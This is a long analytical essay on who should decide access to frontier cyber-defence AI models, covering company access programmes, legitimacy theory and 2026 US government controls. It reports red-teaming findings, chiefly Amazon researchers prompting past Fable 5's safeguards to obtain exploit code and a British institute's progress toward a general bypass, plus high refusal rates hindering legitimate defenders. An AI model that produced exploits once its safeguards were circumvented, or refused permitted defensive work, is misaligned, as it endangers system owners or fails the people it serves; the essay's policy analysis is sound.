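# Can a multi-stakeholder body legitimately decide who gets the most capable defensive AI?

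## What is being rationed, and what a legitimate allocator would need

A frontier defensive AI capability is an AI model's ability, at or near the best that exists, to find flaws in software, check that they are real and repair them. All large programs contain flaws. Most do little harm, but some let an outsider crash a machine, read its data or take control of it, and until recently only a few skilled people could find the serious ones. On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch text, described AI that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic gave the model only to about fifty organisations it chose, so that they could repair their software before anyone used similar models to attack them. OpenAI, its chief rival, runs a similar programme, and the US government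 has taken a growing part in deciding who may join.

An access programme gives selected organisations a model, or a less restricted version of one, that the public cannot use. So far AI companies have written the admission criteria, and outside organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). One alternative is a multi-stakeholder body, in which companies, governments, civil society, technical experts or users share formal decision-making. Whether such a body could choose legitimately depends first on what is scarce and why.

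### One skill, two uses

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to find security flaws. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed computing environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt to find a flaw. The model read the code, identified where it might fail, ran the program to test this, and reported either nothing or a flaw with a working demonstration. To spread the search, the researchers first had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then assigned separate copies of the model to different files. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important enough to pursue.

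One search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. A computer receiving data over the internet acknowledges the ranges of bytes that have arrived. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start value about two billion positions away from the true one. This pushed a subtraction past the largest number the code could hold, so the code treated one number as both below one limit and above another. It then wrote to an address that did not exist, and the machine crashed. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

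The demonstration attached to a vulnerability report proves to the maintainer that the flaw is real, but it is also a good part of what an attacker wants. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes discovering a flaw from developing an exploit, the working attack that uses it. The evidence suggests it would be hard to hand out the first skill while withholding the second. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack; Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which improved patching and exploiting together. Mythos Preview turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

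Even a software fix can help an attacker, because it points to the flaw it repairs. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned Firefox fixes into one-click attacks when the fixes were public in the code but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Carlini and colleagues still expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until something breaks. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if laboratories release models carelessly. The case for choosing who gets access first depends on that transitional period.

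### Three sources of scarcity

Companies create one shortage on purpose by limiting who can use a model without certain safeguards. Since June 2026 Anthropic has offered a single underlying model under two names. The public version, Fable 5, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with those safeguards lifted for a small group of defenders. Both had the same price, $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $50 per million of output. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows the pairing still in place for the successor models. Access to the less restricted version therefore depends on Anthropic's permission, and a rejected organisation cannot get it by offering more money.

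This restriction rests largely on a company's own judgement. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated on 2 June 2026 that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. By 9 June the company had released Fable 5 with safeguards that it called robust enough. Outside testers contributed to that assessment, and Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a general bypass in a brief trial, but Anthropic made the decision. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a similar judgement. OpenAI had concluded that its new model, Astra, could find unknown flaws and build exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it opened the most advanced uses to a small group of testers first. Restrictions also hinder legitimate defenders, many of whom had been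 meeting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Computing power is scarce in a more ordinary way, since one customer's work can slow another's. In the spring Anthropic planned to expand access from about 50 organisations to 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that the administration objected partly on security grounds and partly because it doubted that the company could serve 120 without degrading the government's own use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "Compute is not a constraint". A month later the company gave access to about 150 more organisations, which supports its claim. Yet when Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions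 after two weeks unless there was enough capacity to keep it there. Computing power is therefore probably a constraint, but a company with a mass market can make room for a few hundred privileged users by giving everyone else less.

The tightest limit is the number of people available to check and fix flaws. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covered a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found nine in ten to be real. Anthropic had passed 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The reports were recent, and some fixes go unannounced, so the count understates the repairs, but a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch and some maintainers asked Anthropic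 to slow down. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post on a security mailing list, quoted the company's tally for flaws of every severity, with 1,596 reported and 97 known to be patched. Meanwhile, businesses scanning their own code with a public Anthropic model had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could assign their own staff and did not have to wait for outside volunteers.

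Vetting takes people too. Each new Glasswing member must meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. By September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, about one per cent of 200,000, the lowest figure that "hundreds of thousands" could mean. An access body would take on both the queue for vetting and the maintainers' queue, and admitting more finders would lengthen the second.

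### How long the scarcity lasts

In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Open-weight models are a greater concern because anyone can download and run their parameters, or weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them or bar a user, and users can strip out the safeguards.

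Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the hacking skill of a closed model from February. In October Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The tests differ, so a difference of a month or two between estimates is unsurprising.

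Adding Epoch AI's lag to April suggests that an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026. This date is a projection, and AISI cautioned that its own result could not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, from Risky Business' security newsletter, argues that the narrowing gap is a reason to stop debating restriction at all.

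This conclusion holds for any single model but not for the series. By the time open models approach the April level, the closed frontier has moved. OpenAI placed Astra in its highest risk category in September, and with the same lag, an open equivalent would arrive in March or April 2027. The companies are rationing a head start of roughly half a year, which each new generation renews. Developers of open models can extend it slightly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its controls. A body that took a year to set up would miss the present generation but could still be in time for a later one, and once running, it would have to decide in weeks.

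### Club, commons or neither

Economists classify goods by whether the owner can keep people out and whether one person's use reduces another's. A loaf of bread meets both conditions and is a private good. National defence meets neither and is a public good. A club good, such as a private swimming pool, can be restricted to members, who share it with little loss to one another. James Buchanan analysed these goods in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, is hard to restrict, and each user depletes it.

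Access to a restricted model is easy to deny, since the model runs on servers that can refuse any account. Whether one user's access leaves less for others depends on computing power. Access is a club good when there is spare capacity and a private good, like seats on an aircraft, when capacity runs short. It is not a common-pool resource in either case, so the rules that fishing or farming communities use to share such resources cannot simply be applied to it.

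Buchanan's club model needs a correction because an access programme also affects outsiders. In his theory, a club reaches its best size when the saving from sharing the cost with one more member equals the loss from crowding, which members themselves bear. In an access programme, each new member brings more staff who might leak or misuse the model, and most of that harm would fall on people outside. Much of the benefit would also go to outsiders, since Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its new partners could affect more than 100 million people. A swimming club may set its own size because hardly anyone else is affected, but neither the members of an access programme nor the company that picks them can use that defence.

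The attention of open-source maintainers is a related resource, and it is a true common-pool resource because anyone can send them a bug report and each report takes up hours of their time. An admission rule that ignored this would help people find flaws but exhaust the maintainers who fix them.

### What would give a body the right to choose

Mark Raymond and Laura DeNardis give the most careful definition of multi-stakeholder governance in *Multistakeholderism* (2015). Two or more classes of actor, such as states, firms and civil society groups, must govern together on issues they regard as public. Procedural rules must spread authority among them so that no class simply commands the rest. By this definition, a company that consults officials before choosing its partners does not run a multi-stakeholder body, and neither does a ministry with an industry advisory panel. Anthropic suggested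 in April that an independent third-party body might become the home of its large security projects. It described a body of private- and public-sector organisations, but did not mention users or civil society, or say that the body would decide who is admitted.

Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, and it gives those bound by a decision a reason to accept it even when they lose. Good publicity can make people believe an institution has that right when it doesn't. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. They set it lower than full justice because, they argued, the world needs working institutions before it can agree on what justice requires. An institution must not persist in serious injustice or depart badly from its own stated procedures and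 goals. It must deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, taking into account the burdens of switching. Buchanan and Keohane also require the continuing consent of democratic states, and enough openness for outsiders to check the institution's claims and contest the terms of its accountability.

Two of these conditions are hard for an access body to meet. Changing over is very disruptive when the advantage at stake lasts half a year, so a company that already runs a programme can always reply that reform would use up the head start. Openness conflicts with the need to keep unrepaired flaws secret. Carlini and colleagues faced a version of the second problem when more than 99 per cent of their findings were still unpatched. They published a cryptographic fingerprint of various undisclosed reports and promised the full documents later, which lets outsiders check that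 nobody altered them in between. An access body could do the same with its sensitive admission decisions, and outsiders would eventually learn the reasons.

Scholars of the European Union divide legitimacy differently. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf separated input, meaning who has a say, from output, meaning whether the results serve the people affected. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added throughput, the quality of the procedure. She argues that strong output can partly make up for weak input, and vice versa. Good procedure does little to help a body that fails on either, while corrupt or opaque procedure damages both. Company-run programmes depend almost entirely on output for their legitimacy. Their results are hard to judge from outside, because that would require knowing which flaws a different set of partners would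 have found and fixed. A multi-stakeholder body would start with a stronger claim on input, but would have to show that sharing the decision did not make it too slow to be useful.

Fisheries, internet registries and organ-transplant networks all face some version of this problem, and six questions bring out how each has settled it.

1. **Who owns the resource?** The developers own the models. A body that owns nothing can bind them only if they agree or the law compels them.
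2. **Who writes the admission rule?** This is where input counts most, because the rule settles most cases before anyone applies.
3. **Who applies it?** A test such as "maintains critical software" leaves a good deal to whoever reads the application, and that person may work for a competitor of the applicant.
4. **Who hears appeals?** The answer has to include how fast. An appeal that takes six months outlasts the head start.
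5. **Who pays?** A single funder can close a body by letting a contract lapse, and need not win a vote to do it.
6. **Who can overrule the body?** Such an outside authority, usually a state or a court, is its backstop. The US government has already shown that it can play the part: an export-control directive in 2026 suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations once the government had approved.

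## Company-run access: Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cyber programmes

### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic named eleven outside partners when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), and two sell security products (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others were Apple, the chip makers Broadcom and NVIDIA, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so Anthropic chose them privately, before outsiders knew they could ask for access. The announcement gave no criteria that an organisation could check itself against. Only open-source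 maintainers had a way to apply, through a separate programme called Claude for Open Source.

The list is easy to defend because it covers a lot of software with few accounts. Apple, Google and Microsoft make the operating systems and browsers that most people use, so a fix by any one of them protects a very large number of machines. But some partners also had a commercial interest. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with other security vendors, many of which were scrambling for access, Axios reported. This doesn't prove favouritism, but Anthropic gave no reasons for individual choices, so a rival that missed out had no explanation to check.

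The company offered up to $100 million in model usage credits, which partners could use to find and fix flaws. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs a network that speeds up and protects websites, accounted for 400 of them. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous model. Outsiders could inspect few of the flaws in Anthropic's total, because the industry usually keeps a new flaw quiet for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch comes out.

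On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, without naming any of them. The new group added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first had barely covered. Anthropic also came closer to stating a criterion, saying that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The 100 million figure is an estimate about most partners, not an admission threshold, and Anthropic did not explain how it made the estimate. The figure covers only how many people an attack could affect, not how likely an attack is or how much the model would reduce that likelihood.

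### From invitation to application

For six months Anthropic ran two programmes side by side. Glasswing gave chosen organisations access to Mythos models, and the Cyber Verification Program let vetted security staff use the weaker Opus and Sonnet models with fewer refusals. In August Anthropic began offering Mythos 5's security skills to more defenders through partner firms' products. It also set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic replaced both programmes with a single one that has three tiers and an application form (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

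| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

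Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the evidence a security-testing firm needs for the Red Team tier. A firm can qualify by being a CVE Numbering Authority, which is allowed to assign the standard public identifiers for software flaws, or a full member of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. It can also qualify with a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with none of these must show a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. Anthropic in effect relies partly on other bodies' judgements, so a firm that those bodies exclude starts at a disadvantage here too.

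Applicants must also attest to their own security. For the Defense tier this means multi-factor login and access keys that expire within seven days. The upper tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. By default, everyone must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

Even with written rules, the company keeps a lot of discretion. It may refuse an applicant who has all the listed evidence. The applicant can reapply after only seven days, but to the same company. Anthropic also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. At the top tier, it reviews every application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier, whereas a newcomer has to show that it has authority to test critical systems and list the work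 it cannot do in the tier below. An organisation that Anthropic picked privately in April seems to have an easier route to the least restricted models than one that applies today.

Reuters reported the programme's results so far in *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (Claims Journal, 2026). Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of the flaws have been rated critical or high so far. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. That may well be right, but it assumes that the partners who didn't answer resemble those who did, and enthusiastic users are more likely to fill in a survey. The figures also count flaws found, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until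 it is patched. Anthropic (2026) wrote on 8 October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

On the same day, Anthropic launched a free service that regularly scans open-source projects that opt in, and a programme that sends engineers and models to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. The scanning service avoids part of the admission problem because volunteer maintainers get the findings without the model, so Anthropic need not decide whether to trust them with an attack tool. It must still decide whose code to scan first if demand exceeds supply.

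### OpenAI's two gates

OpenAI began its programme two months before Anthropic. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and later planned to widen it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. It also gave a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to government testing centres in the US and Britain so they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. It introduced the name Daybreak in May and later divided the programme into two tiers, Blue and Red.

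OpenAI describes Blue as the starting point for most security teams. It reduces refusals for defensive work on several general models, but as of late November the newest and strongest, Astra and the GPT-6.2 models, still had their standard safeguards. Red covers authorised test attacks and exploit development. Its members also get fewer refusals on the newest models and can use a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Access to its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. Only organisations can apply for Red, although a few individuals have access as an exception.

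The two companies therefore treat the same person differently. An open-source maintainer working alone can apply to Anthropic for its newest Mythos model with safeguards relaxed for defensive work. OpenAI offers the same maintainer relaxed safeguards only on older models, though it is working on extending them to Astra. The difference may be partly due to how each company's safeguards work. Still, two well-informed developers considered the same risk in the same months and set different limits, which suggests that the facts about the technology allow more than one answer.

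OpenAI's admission rule is also looser on paper than Anthropic's. The company considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. It has not published how much each factor counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much depends on the last one, which is a judgement about benefit to others. A purchase or contract does not guarantee a place. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these checks will not stop all misuse and describes them as one layer on top of the model's other safeguards.

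*OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September the company committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that priority goes to essential services, governments, banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This is the nearest either company has come to publishing an order of preference, but it ranks whole categories, so it does not settle whether a town's water supplier comes before a national bank. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither credits nor access to a model.

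### Who had to wait

Early access to Mythos went mainly to US companies, government agencies and banks, with Britain's AI Security Institute among the exceptions, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. The best-documented case of an organisation waiting for access is ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

In the spring George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, wrote to the European Commission to offer access to a new model. A week earlier Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes both events. Over the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider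 Release* (2026).

ENISA was still negotiating the terms of Anthropic's offer, including how far the company could reach into EU systems when European bodies used its model. A source told Agence Europe, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the priority was a framework for secure access. Some coverage reported the offer as if ENISA already had access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA had both received the model.

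Then the US export-control directive intervened. By 27 June Anthropic had clearance to restore Mythos 5 only to certain US organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026). MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access". ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September. Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, by then, but the agency did not get it, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

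The three-month delay was about half as long as the head start that restricting access provides. Anthropic was only partly responsible, since the US government suspended access and the EU had its own conditions. But the agency of a union of 27 states had no forum in which to press a claim, so it could only negotiate with Anthropic and wait for the US government. In October, version 5.1 became available in every tier of Anthropic's programme, including the one open to individual researchers.

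Both companies also limit what members can do for others. OpenAI bars its members from passing Daybreak on to customers and directs such cases to a separate partner programme. Anthropic lets a security firm use its model for client work if the firm gets further approval and its own staff operate the model. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. A small business that relies on a security supplier therefore benefits only if the supplier has a place in one of these programmes.

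### Two places, four applicants

Suppose a company has two places left and four organisations want them. The company knows how many people a serious breach of each organisation would affect, and how likely such a breach is in the coming year with and without access.

| Applicant | People affected by a breach | Risk without access | Risk with access | Fall in risk | Reach × fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
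| Cloud firm | 400 million | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 4 million |
| Open-source maintainer | 150 million | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 15 million |
| Hospital network abroad | 30 million | 25% | 5% | 20 points | 6 million |
| Water utility | 2 million | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 0.5 million |

The last column shows the expected number of people access would spare from harm. For the maintainer, a ten-percentage-point fall in risk across 150 million people gives 15 million.

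If the company ranks by reach, the cloud firm and the maintainer get the places. If it ranks by reach times the fall in risk, the maintainer and the hospital network get them. If it ranks by the fall in risk alone, the water utility and the hospital network get them.

Each ranking has a sensible defence. Reach is easy to estimate, hard for an applicant to fake, and the closest of the three to what Anthropic said about its June partners. Its pair also spares a surprisingly high 19 million people in expectation. The combined measure spares the most by construction, at 21 million. Ranking by the fall in risk spares only 6.5 million, but it favours the applicants that can most reduce the risk to each person who depends on them. The risk falls by 25 points for a customer of the water utility and by one point for a customer of the cloud firm. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether many small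 benefits can outweigh a few large ones, and a security team has no special insight into the question.

Small changes in the inputs also matter. If access cut the cloud firm's risk to 0.5% instead of 1%, the firm would tie with the hospital network on the combined measure. Nobody can estimate the chance of a breach to within half a percentage point, and the applicant would probably supply much of the evidence. The table also counts every affected person equally, although a breach that exposes someone's email is less serious than one that halts their cancer treatment. If the cloud breach were somehow more than one and a half times as bad per person as the hospital one, the cloud firm would take the second place.

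Nationality restrictions can also change the result. Suppose the company may admit only domestic organisations, and the hospital network is the only foreign applicant. The cloud firm takes its place, and the combined measure now gives the same pair as reach. A company could claim to follow the most impartial formula and still admit the largest domestic firms.

The maintainer is the safest choice, since it wins under two of the three rankings. It would keep its place on the combined measure even if a lack of time to write patches cut its gain to a third. But if Anthropic's free scanning works well, the maintainer needs a place least, because it could get most of the benefit without the model. The two places would then go to the hospital network and the cloud firm.

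### Whether the company should choose

The best argument for leaving the decision with the companies is speed. Many of Anthropic's partners were using the model before the company announced the programme, and it named a further intake of about 150 organisations eight weeks later. A body of governments, firms and civil society groups would have struggled to set itself up in that time. The argument is weaker now that the programmes have run for most of a year. The companies have had time to write detailed rules, and an outside body could have used that time to do the same. Anthropic suggested such a body in April as a possibility for the medium term, but when it rebuilt the programme in October it kept the vetting to itself, with the US government involved at the top.

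Companies also know their own models best. They can see which requests get past the safeguards, and they hold the usage records that reveal misuse. An outside body would depend on their reports, at least at first. This knowledge helps estimate the numbers in the invented example, such as how far access would lower a utility's risk, but it does not help anyone decide whether to rank by reach or by the fall in risk. On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison responded to the claim that the software industry needed time to prepare by writing that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). One can agree with him that somebody had to restrict the model and still doubt that Anthropic should pick the exceptions.

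Liability may be a reason to let the developer decide who gets access, because victims and regulators will pursue the developer if a member misuses the model. But the developer faces little legal risk from refusing access, since a utility that was turned down and then breached would find it very hard to sue over help it never received. A developer that fears lawsuits will therefore favour large, well-known organisations with excellent security, which are often the ones that need the model least.

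The remaining argument for letting companies decide who gets access is that they own the models. Companies ordinarily choose their customers, and a charity may fund one hospital and not another without holding a vote. But the argument fails because it wrongly assumes that a rejected organisation is no worse off than it was before the model existed.

Unlike the charity's unlucky hospital, a rejected organisation faces new dangers. Partners' public fixes can guide attackers to copies that nobody has updated, and each new member is another possible source of leaks.

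The case against private discretion begins with the people who rely on the rejected applicants. They bear part of the risk but have no vote, no hearing and no published reasons. A company cannot answer them by pointing to its expertise, because the three rankings differ over whose safety counts for more, which expertise does not settle. The companies also have a commercial interest. Axios observed in June, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both considering selling shares to the public, that selective access lets them limit dangerous capabilities to trusted users while still making money from them. That interest does not make their choices wrong, but it gives those who lose out good reason to doubt them.

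A defender of the companies can reply that nobody else has clear standing to decide who gets access either. An elected government comes closest, since it has a mandate to weigh its own citizens' risks against one another, but it has no such mandate from the patients of a hospital network abroad.

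## Government-run access: the United States in 2026

The US government gained a say over access to the strongest models in steps, without any new law from Congress. When the White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview in the spring, Anthropic did not say whether it would challenge the government's authority to limit the model, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. By the summer, that authority had become much more concrete.

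### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, a company building a new model can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking skill. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The company and the government work together to choose those partners.

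Each step is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also says that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the government. Executive orders usually include that clause, but here it means that an organisation left off the partner list cannot use the order to contest its exclusion.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period comes before release to partners, although much of the press described it as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long the partners' early access may last, require release to everyone else, or set a date for it. A company and the government could in principle keep a model among partners permanently.

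The review also shortens defenders' head start. Developers of open-weight models keep working while officials test, so a 30-day review can use up a sixth of a six-month head start. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an earlier plan reportedly allowed 90 days, until companies lobbied against it. A 90-day review would have used up half of the six months.

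The order directs CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, to make security tools easier to get for agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Where appropriate, the tools may include covered frontier models. These organisations are very different from the ones Anthropic picked in April. The water utility in the invented example, which lost out under two of the three rankings, would be high on this list.

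But the order doesn't rank rural hospitals against community banks. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the order relies on existing budgets and doesn't make clear how agencies would pay for the extra tools.

### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

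The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same exploit task on eight other models, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders with access to the models could test it. If it is right, the government took a model away from defenders around the world to stop something that attackers could already do without it.

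It is less certain which law the government used, because it did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly often to stop chip makers from supplying particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one so broadly, against every foreigner in the world.

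The government lifted the ban in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June it removed the remaining controls. According to 9to5Mac's description of the Commerce Secretary's letter, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity.

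Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. The company promised officials early access to its strongest models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and significant computing power for government testing and research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refuses harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the ban modestly improved safety but greatly strengthened the government's bargaining position.

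On 26 June, before the ban had ended, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. It had shared the partners' names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the ban, so fear of being treated like Anthropic cannot be the whole reason it agreed to the request.

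### What Gold Eagle does

On 14 July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. The Treasury manages it with help from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. Open-source software groups and companies that run critical infrastructure also take part.

The clearinghouse takes in reports of flaws, checks that they are real, and removes duplicates so that two teams do not work on the same bug. Engineers from government and industry then rank the flaws and work on fixes. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that receives the reports, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Gold Eagle also looks for flaws itself, using Mythos and other models.

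The clearinghouse matters for the backlog of unrepaired flaws at least as much as for the shortage of models. One checked and ranked report helps a maintainer more than five unchecked versions of it. But a store of serious, unpatched flaws is an excellent target for spies, and the Congressional Research Service warned about gathering such data in federal systems. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that officials were still building a way to share the flaws without leaking them at the time of the launch.

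Gold Eagle's legal basis and funding were also insecure. A senior official told reporters that it depended on a 2015 information-sharing law due to expire in September, and asked Congress to renew the law. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for a clearinghouse in its budget for the 2027 financial year.

### Who approves the partners

Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models. The report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed sources. One said that future releases through Glasswing and Daybreak, the company-run programmes, would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, and said decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

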